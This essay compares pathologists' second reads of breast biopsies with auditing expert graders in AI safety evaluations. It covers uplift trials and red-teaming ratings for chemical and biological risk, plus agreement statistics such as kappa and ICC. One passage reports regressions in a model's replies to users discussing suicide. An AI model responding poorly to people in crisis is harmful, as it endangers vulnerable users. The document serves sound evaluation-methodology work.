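# Second readers in pathology as a model for auditing expert grading in AI safety evaluations

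## How pathologists read slides and how experts grade AI outputs

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease by examining tissue, cells and body fluids. When a surgeon removes part of a breast lump, a pathologist examines it under a microscope and reports what it is, and the patient's treatment largely depends on that report. Two competent pathologists can report different findings from the same tissue. Pathologists have spent decades measuring how often this happens, and one of their main remedies is the second read, in which another expert examines the case.

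Some tests of artificial intelligence depend on the same sort of judgement. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause, or does cause, a specified harm. Software can mark many of these tests, as it would a multiple-choice exam. For others the developer needs an expert grader, a person with specialist knowledge who scores what a model wrote or what people produced with its help. A virologist might score a laboratory plan, and a psychiatrist might score a chatbot's reply to someone who mentions suicide. There are often very few such graders, and nobody has studied their consistency for nearly as long as pathologists have studied their own. Pathology's second readers are a possible model for auditing these graders, though the analogy is better in some places than in others.

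### From slide to signed report

In a breast biopsy, a doctor takes tissue through a hollow needle or cuts it out whole. Laboratory staff preserve the tissue, embed it in wax, shave off slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and mount them on glass. Slices that thin are nearly transparent, so staff stain them, normally with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink.

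The pathologist then looks at the shape of the cells, how they are arranged and whether they have crossed their normal boundaries. A case usually comes with several slides. If these leave doubt, the pathologist can ask for slices from deeper in the tissue, or for immunohistochemical stains, which use antibodies to mark particular proteins. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) tested 115 practising US pathologists on a simpler version of the job. They saw one slide per case and were told the woman's age and the type of biopsy.

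Helliwell and Allen (2009) described the pathology report as a written opinion in *Quality assurance in histopathology and cytopathology reporting practice*, guidance for Britain's Royal College of Pathologists that the College has since archived. They expected legitimate differences of opinion in some clinical contexts, and noted that one specimen cannot always settle the diagnosis, which sometimes requires a repeat biopsy or the passage of time. One named pathologist signs the report and takes responsibility for it. If colleagues disagreed about the case, the report should either reach a clear conclusion or explain how the clinician could reach one. If a later meeting changes the diagnosis, the pathologist issues a supplementary report.

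### Four categories on a continuous scale

The reading is a judgement because disease varies by degrees and treatment does not. Elmore and colleagues describe breast tissue as a continuum from benign to malignant on which pathologists impose boundaries. The boundaries are there because the patient and her doctors have to decide what to do next. The study sorted 14 diagnostic terms into four categories, which will serve as the running example from here on:

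- Benign without atypia: the cells look normal. They may or may not have multiplied more than usual, but treatment rarely depends on which.
- Atypia, short for atypical hyperplasia: the cells have multiplied and begun to look or arrange themselves abnormally, though not enough to count as cancer. The woman's risk of later cancer is higher, and her doctors may suggest closer surveillance or preventive drugs.
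- Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS): cells that look cancerous have grown inside the milk ducts without breaking through the duct wall. Treatment can include surgery, radiation and hormonal therapy.
- Invasive carcinoma: the cancer has broken through into the surrounding tissue, from where it can spread. Nearly a quarter of US breast biopsies show it.

Diagnostic boundaries can be arbitrary. One widely taught rule separates atypia from the mildest DCIS by size, so the same-looking growth is called DCIS once it extends beyond about two millimetres, although nothing in the biology changes at that size.

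Pathologists find some diagnostic boundaries much easier to judge than others. For example, 28 of the 29 pathologists who read one of the study's invasive cancers called it invasive. Of the 27 who read a slide that the study's expert panel had classed as atypia, 13 agreed with the panel, nine called it benign and five called it DCIS. Across the whole study, 75.3% of readings matched the panel, and agreement was also highest for invasive cancer and lowest for atypia. Atypia is found in 4 to 10% of breast biopsies, which Elmore and colleagues estimate to be about 64,000 to 160,000 American women a year.

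### Discordance, error and harm

Discordance is a difference between two readers' conclusions on the same case, whether or not either is wrong. The 27 readings of that atypia slide are discordant. Identifying errors requires a reference grade, the answer treated as correct when readers are scored. Pathologists call it the reference diagnosis, and an expert panel usually sets it. Compared with the panel's diagnosis, nine readers under-graded the slide, giving it a less severe category, and five over-graded it.

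It is harder to say whether those 14 readers were mistaken. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that they had no evidence that the panel's categories predicted patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did. On a borderline slide, an "error" may be little more than a disagreement with the panel about where to draw the line.

Other errors are clear-cut. One case in the study was mostly DCIS with a tiny spot where the cancer had begun to invade. Two of the three panel members missed the spot when they read the slide independently, and the panel confirmed it only when they met. A majority vote of the independent readings would have recorded the wrong diagnosis. If all three had missed it, there would have been no discordance, and comparing the readers with one another would not have revealed the error.

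Many disagreements between pathologists do not harm the patient, so counting disagreements in an audit does not measure harm. Some errors do have serious consequences. If a pathologist reads atypia as DCIS, a woman may have surgery, radiation or hormonal therapy that she did not need. If a pathologist reads benign tissue as atypia, she may face years of extra scans and worry. Under-grading can leave a dangerous lesion untreated. But two pathologists who disagree about the type of benign change will usually recommend the same care, and a mistake that a colleague catches before treatment may cause only some delay.

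Pathologists use several kinds of second read. The least formal is asking a colleague in the department to look at a puzzling slide. For certain diagnoses, some departments require a second pathologist to formally review the case and sign the report before it goes out. Before treatment, a tumour board of pathologists, surgeons, oncologists and radiologists (in Britain, a multidisciplinary team meeting) may discuss the patient, and the pathologist who presents the case reviews the slides for it. When a patient changes hospital, pathologists at the new one may re-read the original slides. Departments also audit signed cases later to check the diagnoses. Helliwell and Allen warn that "double reporting" can refer to almost any of these, from a quick look that confirms the category to a full review of every slide together with the patient's scans. The second pathologist may or may not know the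 first one's conclusion. Withholding it is a form of blinding. Without blinding, agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because the first answer may have influenced the second.

### What expert graders do

Much of the public detail about expert grading comes from system cards, the documents that AI developers publish alongside new models. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, is fairly specific in its system cards about how experts score chemical and biological risk.

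One job for expert graders is to score written plans, usually in an uplift trial, which measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes such a trial. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. Some had only the internet, and others also had a model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

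Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a later trial in which participants had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", each marking a flaw that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. The twelve participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the ten who used an older model. A gate works much like the line between atypia and DCIS. A step in a protocol can be slightly vague, badly incomplete or wrong, and a grader has to decide when the flaw is serious enough to make the procedure fail. In a separate trial of the same model, several outside experts independently evaluated the plans that ten participants wrote, which is close to a pathologist's second read.

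Experts can also rate single responses. Anthropic mostly disregards these when it studies weapons because it considers catastrophic harm to require long, multi-step work. They matter more in mental health, where one bad reply could harm a person in crisis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Such a finding depends on clinicians or software sorting individual replies into better and worse. For a clinician, the task resembles reading a slide because the item is short, every reader sees the same one, and the hard cases are near a boundary between grades. Psychiatrists could disagree, for instance, about whether to pass a reply that is kind and includes a crisis line but misses how much danger the person is in.

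The grading task least like reading a slide is judging a model after a long red-teaming session, in which experts try to get harmful help from it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic had experts develop scenarios with the model and then rate them on two scales. Uplift ran from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer), and feasibility ran from 0 to 3. Two chemistry experts rated the model's uplift as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated it 0.

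Each chemist rated a scenario that they had personally worked out with the model, so the gap between their ratings reflects both how strict they were and what happened in their sessions. A gap that wide would be startling if pathologists were reading the same breast slide. An expert who asks better questions may get better help from the model. One of the experts who tested Mythos Preview also cautioned that the model may seem most helpful where users know least, partly because they cannot spot its errors there. Graders are also not always independent of the work they grade. Anthropic had outside experts grade the uplift trials for Mythos 5, but the red-teamers graded the feasibility of their own scenarios.

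Sometimes graders must estimate a quantity that nobody can look up. After one team exercise with Mythos 5, experts judged that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a later system card, quotes graders' estimates for other exercises of 15 working days with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 with Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, because nobody did the work without AI.

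### The two jobs side by side

| | Pathologist reading a breast biopsy | Expert grader in a safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Item read | Stained slides, which other readers can re-read | A written plan, a single reply, or the grader's own session with a model |
| Scale | Four ordered categories | Rubric points and critical failures; 0–4 for uplift and 0–3 for feasibility |
| Time per item | About 16 minutes in the study by Elmore and colleagues | Not given for the plans above; participants had 16 hours or more to write one |
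| Reference available | An expert panel's diagnosis, sometimes the later course of the disease | A rubric for plans; no agreed answer for a red-teaming session |
| Consequence of a mistake | Wrong treatment for one patient | Wrong safeguards for everyone who uses the model |

The figure of 16 minutes per slide is rough, because participants reported an average of 16 hours for the 60 slides and the accompanying teaching programme together, and the study credited no one with more than 20 hours.

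The last row depends on how a developer turns grades into decisions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated a median uplift grade of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. For a higher threshold, concerning novel weapons, it looked for a grade of 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three of them. In a panel of nine, one person's choice between a 3 and a 4 could decide whether that sign appears, though the company also weighs automated tests. No expert gave Mythos Preview a 4. Two months later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold but described this as a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and it restricted frontier biology research in the public version anyway. Grading too low risks releasing a model with too little protection, while grading too high can keep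 a useful tool from legitimate biologists. For Mythos 5.1, the expert panel behind the decision may have had fewer than ten members, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

One result from that model shows why the graders' reliability matters. Anthropic reported an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, wrote strategies for protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had plant specialists and three had generalists, and the same graders scored them all. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may well be right, but graders whose scores were mostly noise would also have failed to tell the submissions apart,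 and the scores alone cannot rule this out. A pathology department with the same doubt about its own readers would probably have several of them read the same cases independently, then compare their answers. Can audits like that measure how reliable the expert graders of AI are?

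## Measuring agreement and choosing the number of graders

An audit of this kind starts with two experts grading the same items independently. Suppose two biologists each mark 100 of a model's responses as dangerous or safe and give the same answer on 90. Their percent agreement, the share of items they grade the same way, is 90%. With more than two graders, percent agreement is the share of pairs of graders who give the same answer. It is 35% for the atypia slide described earlier, on which 27 pathologists split three ways, and 93% for the invasive cancer that all but one reader recognised.

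Percent agreement is easy to compute and understand, and any audit should report it. But some of that agreement is due to chance. Two graders who marked responses by tossing coins would agree on about half of them.

### Subtracting chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, which statisticians call Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

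Chance agreement is how often the graders would match if each kept their own overall share of "dangerous" marks but assigned them at random. Say the two biologists grade 100 responses. They agree that 45 are dangerous and 45 are safe, and each flags five more that the other passes. They therefore agree on 90% of the responses, and each has flagged half. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "dangerous" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "safe", or 0.50. Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

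Researchers often describe kappa values in words. Richard Landis and Gary Koch suggested in 1977 that a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect, but they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of AI models as graders, treats 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. These cut-offs are a useful rough guide, but an audit should not pass or fail graders on them, because kappa depends heavily on how common each category is.

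### When dangerous responses are rare

Most responses in a safety evaluation may be harmless. Suppose the biologists again agree on 90 of 100 responses, but this time they both rate two as dangerous and 88 as safe. Each still flags five that the other passes.

| | Danger common | Danger rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say dangerous | 45 | 2 |
| Both say safe | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first says dangerous | 5 | 5 |
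| Only the second says dangerous | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on the dangerous class | 90% | 29% |
| Agreement on the safe class | 90% | 95% |

Each biologist now flags seven responses, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. The biologists' observed agreement is only three percentage points higher, out of a possible 13. In a more extreme example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, one of two labels applies 95% of the time, so raters should match on 90.5% of items by chance, and an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

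The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid this collapse. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that graders guess only on items they find hard, so it makes little sense to treat all their answers as possible guesses. With two categories, AC1's chance agreement is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average share of responses that the graders flag. Here chance agreement is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.13, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.89.

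Agreement on the same 100 pairs of answers is "fair" by one statistic and "almost perfect" by another, and both calculations are correct. AC1 is high because the biologists agree about the many safe responses, which is reassuring if the aim is to avoid false alarms. If the aim is to find dangerous responses, the relevant figure is agreement on the dangerous class. This is twice the number of responses that both biologists flagged, divided by the total number of flags, which gives 4 / 14, or 29%. When one biologist flags a response, there is therefore a 29% chance that the other flagged it too.

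In a case like this, the audit should publish the four counts, percent agreement, agreement on each class, and both kappa and AC1. Publishing only the highest statistic would be misleading. Publishing only kappa would be too, because a reader could not tell whether a low value came from a rare category or careless graders. The four counts also show whether one grader flags more responses than the other. If the first biologist had flagged all ten disputed responses and the second none of them, kappa would be 0.26, almost the same as before. But the first would have flagged 12 responses in total and the second only 2, which would suggest that they use different thresholds.

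The audit also needs to give a margin of error. Under a standard large-sample formula, the 95% interval is about 0.68 to 0.92 for the kappa of 0.80 and about −0.09 to 0.56 for the kappa of 0.23. The second interval is wider because that estimate depends almost entirely on the 12 responses that at least one biologist flagged. Adding responses that are clearly safe would hardly narrow it. Adding dangerous or nearly dangerous responses would be better, as long as the audit makes clear that the new kappa describes a sample with more of these responses than graders normally see.

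### Ordered categories and incomplete data

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike. That is reasonable for unordered categories, such as types of hazard, but it wastes information when the categories have an order. A pathologist who calls DCIS benign is further from the reference than one who calls it atypia. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

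A gap of two categories counts twice as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. The choice can change the result considerably, so auditors should choose the weights before they see the grades.

The numbers assigned to the categories may also be a poor guide to how serious a mistake is. With Anthropic's uplift threshold of 2, for instance, a disagreement between 1 and 2 could matter more than one between 2 and 3, although both are one step apart. To account for this, an auditor can also report how often graders' scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

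Kappa in its basic form also needs two graders who have both scored everything. Expert panels are rarely so neat, because people drop out or have time for only some of the items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, tolerates missing scores and can treat the categories as ordered or unordered:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Haldar and Hockenmaier chose it for these reasons, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare categories. In the example above it comes to 0.24, practically the same as kappa.

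### Scores on a scale

A rubric total out of 96 is a number, and the usual statistic for numbers is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items scored. To compute it, an auditor splits the variance of the scores into three parts. Call the variance between items I, the variance between lenient and strict graders G, and everything left over E. The last part includes a grader's peculiar reaction to one plan, as well as plain inconsistency. Then:

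ICC(2,1) = I / (I + G + E)

ICC(2,k) = I / (I + (G + E) / k)

ICC(2,1) is the reliability of one grader's score, while ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the mean of k graders' scores. The 2 stands for a design in which every grader scores every item, and both the graders and the items are samples from larger populations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the formulas for working these out from a table of n items and k graders. They use three mean squares from an analysis of variance, for items (MSI), graders (MSG) and residual error (MSE):

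ICC(2,1) = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) × MSE + (k / n) × (MSG − MSE))

ICC(2,k) = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (MSG − MSE) / n)

An audit can give a very different picture of agreement depending on whether it reports the ICC for a single expert or for scores averaged across a panel. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to score 18 simulated counselling sessions in which an AI model played the counsellor. On four of the five scales, the single-expert ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26, while the ICC for averaged scores was between 0.79 and 0.84. In a widely used guide by Terry Koo and Mae Li, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and anything higher is excellent. On those four scales, then, the panel's averaged scores had good reliability even though a single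 expert's scores had poor reliability. The averaged ICC does not apply if a developer plans to have one expert grade each response.

The fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing, had a single-expert ICC of only 0.03. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so the experts had little to judge. An ICC can be low because the graders are erratic or because the items are nearly alike. Either could also explain why graders in the crop-protection exercise from the previous section could not tell specialists' strategies from generalists'. An auditor can distinguish between the two explanations by including some items that plainly differ in quality.

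Both formulas above measure absolute agreement, which requires graders to give the same number. Consistency is a weaker standard that requires only the same ordering and spacing, so its single-grader formula, I / (I + E), leaves out the variance between graders. Suppose a strict expert gives four scenarios uplift grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient one gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The consistency ICC is 1, and so is an ordinary correlation coefficient, which, as Li and colleagues point out, ignores shifts in calibration. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. The strict expert puts two scenarios at or above Anthropic's threshold of 2, and the lenient one puts three at or above it.

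Consistency is enough when the same experts grade two models and the only question is which model scored higher. The audit needs absolute agreement when the evaluation compares a model's score with a fixed threshold.

| What the graders produce | Statistic | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories, two graders | Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa | Kappa falls when one category is rare |
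| A rare category | Kappa, AC1 and agreement on each class | AC1 can be high when graders disagree about the rare class |
| Ordered categories, two graders | Weighted kappa | The result depends on the weights |
| Several graders, some scores missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Rare categories affect it as they affect kappa |
| Numerical scores | ICC(2,1) or ICC(2,k) | Similar items make it low |

### How many graders does each item need?

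If one grader is unreliable, the mean of several should be better. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the single-grader ICC, then:

reliability of the mean of k graders = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A study of psychiatrists, discussed in a later section, reported a single-grader ICC of 0.269. For three graders, the formula gives 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525.

| Graders per item | Reliability of their mean |
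|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.746 |
| 9 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.90 |

It takes nine graders to pass an ICC of 0.75, and 25 to reach 0.90. Few developers will find 25 qualified virologists for every plan. Improving the reliability of individual graders instead may be much cheaper. With a single-grader ICC of 0.5, three graders would reach 0.75.

The formula is also useful for checking published figures. The high averages that Kiuchi and colleagues report are about what it gives for 15 graders, but each session received only eight to ten ratings. For nine graders, the formula gives roughly 0.69 to 0.76 on those four scales. Kiuchi and colleagues also warn against treating the averages as the reliability of the scores they actually used.

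Averaging does less for borderline categories. Suppose a hospital picked three pathologists at random from a large group who would split on the atypia slide as the 27 readers did. A majority would choose atypia 47% of the time, no better than the 48% for a single reader. All three would give different answers 18% of the time. The extra readers would reveal that the slide is contentious, but they would not settle the diagnosis.

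A more serious limit is that averaging reduces only the errors that graders do not share. With k independent graders, the variance that individual errors add to the mean is 1/k of what it would be with one grader. But if every biologist on a panel overestimates the difficulty of a laboratory technique and therefore grades a plan one point too low, the mean will be one point too low whether the panel has three graders or 300. The ICC does not reveal this error, because lowering all scores by a point leaves the variation between items unchanged.

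Some shared biases even raise the ICC. Suppose real differences in danger between plans contribute a variance of 1, the graders' shared taste for fluent writing 0.5, and individual error 3. The ICC is then 1.5 / 4.5, or 0.33, for a single grader and 0.82 for the average of nine. But a third of the variance the graders agree on comes from their taste for fluency. Adding graders with the same taste would make the score more repeatable without making it a better measure of danger.

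Kiuchi and colleagues found something similar when they had four AI systems score the counselling sessions three times each. For overall quality, the ICC between runs of the same system ranged from 0.51 to 0.82. But all four systems scored the sessions 1.17 to 1.93 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale, and further runs would not have closed that gap. Two panels can also disagree even when each is consistent. Li and colleagues found high reliability within a panel of 12 graduate students and within a panel of six AI models, but lower agreement between the students' average scores and the models'.

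### More graders or more items?

A grading budget can pay for more graders per item or for more items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) of Google Research illustrate the choice with a restaurant where either a thousand people each try one meal or 20 people all try the same 50 meals. They conclude that the usual one to five graders per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

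The evidence comes from a simulation in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). It drew on real datasets in which several people had labelled each item, including 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. The researchers used these datasets to estimate how opinion tends to divide on an item. The simulator could then generate new items with realistic levels of disagreement, and as many labels for each as the researchers wanted.

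Next, the simulator created two imaginary models. Model A's labels came from the same distribution as the human ones, so A was as good as a model could be. The simulator added noise to model B's labels to make B worse. The researchers compared both models with the human labels and checked whether the test could detect that A was better. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of label total, from 100 to 50,000, and number of raters per item, from one to 500.

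The best design depended on the metric used to score the models. For accuracy, the share of items on which a model's most common label matched the most common human label, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five sets of labels. Total variation compares the full spread of answers, so it distinguishes a 55–45 split from a 95–5 split. With this metric, the design that reached statistical significance with the fewest labels used between 40 and 240 raters per item and never needed more than 1,000 labels in total. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a companion study with seven datasets, also found that as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results for the same budget.

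These simulations treated every label as coming from a new person, but in practice a strict rater is strict on item after item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same raters across items and found that the tests became less certain. With a metric based on the spread of labels, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments. The team also repeated the exercise with only five of the 123 chatbot raters. Drawing repeatedly from five people cannot show how anyone else would have rated the conversations, and the team acknowledges that oversampling from small pools is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings.

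This evidence alone probably doesn't justify hiring more than ten biologists per plan. Most of the data came from lay people judging matters such as offensiveness, where the range of opinion is part of what the researchers want to know. Whether a laboratory step would fail, however, is a question of fact, even if experts dispute it. Replies about suicide are somewhere in between, since clinicians may disagree about both the danger and the proper response.

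The simulated task also differed from a safety evaluation, in which the model produces the item and the expert grades it. In the simulation, the models labelled items and the human labels were the answer key. Model B was noisier on every item, so a handful of items could be enough to expose it. For the chatbot conversations, the cheapest design under total variation had 80 raters and only about six conversations. A real model might be dangerous on only five requests in 100, and a test with six requests could easily miss all of them. Pandita and colleagues did not explore other kinds of noise, and they did not have the budget to check their recommendations on newly collected labels.

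Evidence from professional graders favours grading more items over having more graders per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had 13 professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators scoring each translation. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies from these scores and measured how often all the significant differences between systems in one study pointed the same way in another. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend using one translator per document rather than using two and covering half as many documents.

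Their data also show why the answer depends on the purpose of the grading. Graders who disagree about many individual items can still mostly agree about which system is better. On a single document, the average rank correlation between two translators was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese, where 1 means identical rankings of the systems and 0 means unrelated ones. Over all the documents that both translators had scored, it rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

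Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a related result for finding the more accurate of two models that sort items into two classes. They show that labelling more items once each is better than labelling the same items repeatedly. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that this holds for large enough budgets and under certain assumptions.

But these comparisons include only the cost of the ratings. In an uplift trial, each additional protocol is expensive too, because it requires another participant, so adding graders per protocol may well be the cheaper way to improve the result. A model can write a thousand single replies in minutes, so it makes sense to spread the experts over many replies, unless the developer needs a dependable verdict on each one.

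### Finding the largest source of variation

Generalizability theory helps with such decisions. It extends the ICC by dividing the variation in scores among as many sources as the design can separate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, applies it to raters' scores of models' answers to test items. Some variance comes from real differences between models, some from item difficulty, and some from rater strictness. Some also comes from interactions, such as when one expert particularly likes one model's style. Occasions can add variance too, since an expert may grade more harshly in September than in March, or at the end of a long day.

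A generalizability study first estimates these components from a pilot. A decision study then uses them to predict how well other designs would work. Suppose that, in a pilot with plans from one model, an estimated 27% of the variance in single scores comes from the plans, 10% from the graders' general severity and 63% from everything else. The developer can collect 90 gradings and wants to estimate the model's average score. The variance of that average is the plan component divided by the number of plans, plus the grader component divided by the number of graders, plus the remainder divided by 90.

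| Design with 90 gradings | Standard error of the model's average |
|---|---|
| One expert grades 90 plans | 0.33 |
| Three experts each grade the same 30 plans | 0.22 |
| Six experts each grade the same 15 plans | 0.20 |
| Nine experts each grade the same 10 plans | 0.21 |
| Nine experts each grade 10 different plans | 0.15 |

The standard errors are in units of the standard deviation of a single score. Giving all the grading to one expert is the worst choice, because that person's severity affects the whole average. Sharing 90 different plans among nine experts is the best, if the developer can obtain that many plans. But each plan then gets only one grade, so the developer can't measure agreement. A sensible compromise is to have all the experts grade a small common set and divide the rest among them.

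In a comparison of two models, each expert should grade both models' answers to the same task. The expert's general severity then affects both scores equally, so it does not change the difference between them. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend this arrangement for translation. This arrangement does not correct for an expert's preference for one model's style.

With very few graders, the estimates are imprecise. If an auditor estimates the variance in severity from three experts' average scores, the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times the estimate, even if those averages follow a normal distribution. With nine experts, it runs from a little under half to a little under four times. An audit of three experts can show that they disagree, but it provides little information about how much a fourth would differ from them.

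### Does a grader agree with themselves?

The leftover variance in these studies mixes a grader's settled opinion of a particular item with momentary inconsistency. Separating the two requires having the same person grade the same item again. Haldar and Hockenmaier call the consistency between such repeated grades self-reliability. They note that researchers routinely report it in essay grading and clinical diagnosis, but that existing benchmarks for evaluating generated text contain no such data for their human graders. They measured it in AI graders by having three models repeatedly judge whether summaries were accurate, with the same prompt and settings each time. The models' Krippendorff's alphas with themselves were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79.

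How consistently graders score the same items twice limits how well they can agree with each other. If two experts' scores each correlate at 0.6 with their own earlier scores, and their errors are independent, the expected correlation between the two experts cannot exceed 0.6. An auditor who finds agreement close to that limit should work on making each expert more consistent, perhaps with shorter sessions or clearer rubric items. If each expert is consistent but the experts disagree, they are probably applying different standards.

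To measure self-agreement, an auditor can return some earlier items to each grader's queue without marking them as repeats, once the grader has had time to forget them. This is easy with short replies. A long laboratory plan is harder to forget, and a grader who remembers the earlier score may repeat it, which would make self-agreement look higher than it is. After a red-teaming session, the expert can rate the old transcript again but cannot repeat the conversation with the model as if it were new.

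## Building a test set with reference grades

Graders who agree with one another, and with their own earlier scores, may still be wrong. To measure how often they are right, an auditor needs a test set, a fixed collection of cases with reference grades. The Breast Pathology Study, the project by Elmore and colleagues used as the running example, is a good model. The team explained in detail how they built their test set, and other pathologists then criticized the results, so its weak points are well known.

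### Choosing the slides

*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) describes how the team chose 240 test cases from 19,498 biopsies of women in New Hampshire and Vermont. They sorted the biopsies into 20 groups by the original pathologist's diagnosis, the woman's age and the density of her breast tissue, then drew cases at random from each group. A panel of three experts reviewed 336 cases on freshly cut slides. The team then grouped these cases again, using the panel's diagnoses in place of the original ones, and drew the final 240 at random from within the groups.

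The random draws matter because people who pick slides by hand often choose textbook examples or notoriously hard cases. The team rejected cases for reasons such as too little tissue on the slide, but never for being ambiguous.

The team wanted precise figures for atypia and DCIS, so they oversampled both, meaning they included more of these cases than a random sample would. Atypia and DCIS each made up 30% of the test set, benign tissue another 30%, and invasive cancer 10%. A random sample of 240 would have contained only about 10 to 24 cases of atypia.

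The team divided the cases into four sets of 60, balanced by diagnosis, age, breast density and difficulty, and each participant read one set. Sixty slides read by 100 pathologists are enough to detect fairly small differences between groups of cases, but not to judge one pathologist. If someone matches the reference on 75% of 60 slides, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. For the 18 atypia slides alone, it is more than 20 points. An auditor therefore needs more items per grader to compare individual graders than to measure how the group performs.

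### Setting the reference diagnoses

The three panel members were internationally recognised breast pathologists. Each read every slide alone, without knowing the original diagnosis or what the others thought. All three agreed on 180 of the 240 cases, or 75%. For the other 60, they used a modified Delphi method.

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method for military forecasting. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as asking anonymous experts the same questions several times and sharing the others' answers with them. Typically, a facilitator collects answers privately, circulates a summary without names and asks everyone to answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior or talkative person to sway the group.

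The breast panel kept the private first round but dropped the anonymity. The experts got their original readings back, looked at the slide together through a microscope with several eyepieces, and discussed it until all three agreed. This lets one expert point out something the others overlooked, such as the tiny spot of invasion that two panel members had missed. But nobody can tell afterwards whether the other two were persuaded or just gave in.

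In its meetings, the panel sometimes settled on a diagnosis that no more than one member had given at first. Of the 720 first readings, 70 differed from the final diagnosis, but only 60 would have differed if the majority had prevailed in all 60 disputed cases. The extra ten imply that the panel departed from the majority, or settled a case that had none, about ten times.

In *The Impact of Next‐Generation Sequencing on Interobserver Agreement and Diagnostic Accuracy*, a panel of nine skin specialists instead set reference diagnoses for 39 cases by a vote of more than two-thirds. The panel also had genetic results that readers in the first round did not. Giving the panel extra information seems a good idea where possible, because a reference grade deserves more trust if the panel knew more than the people it is judging.

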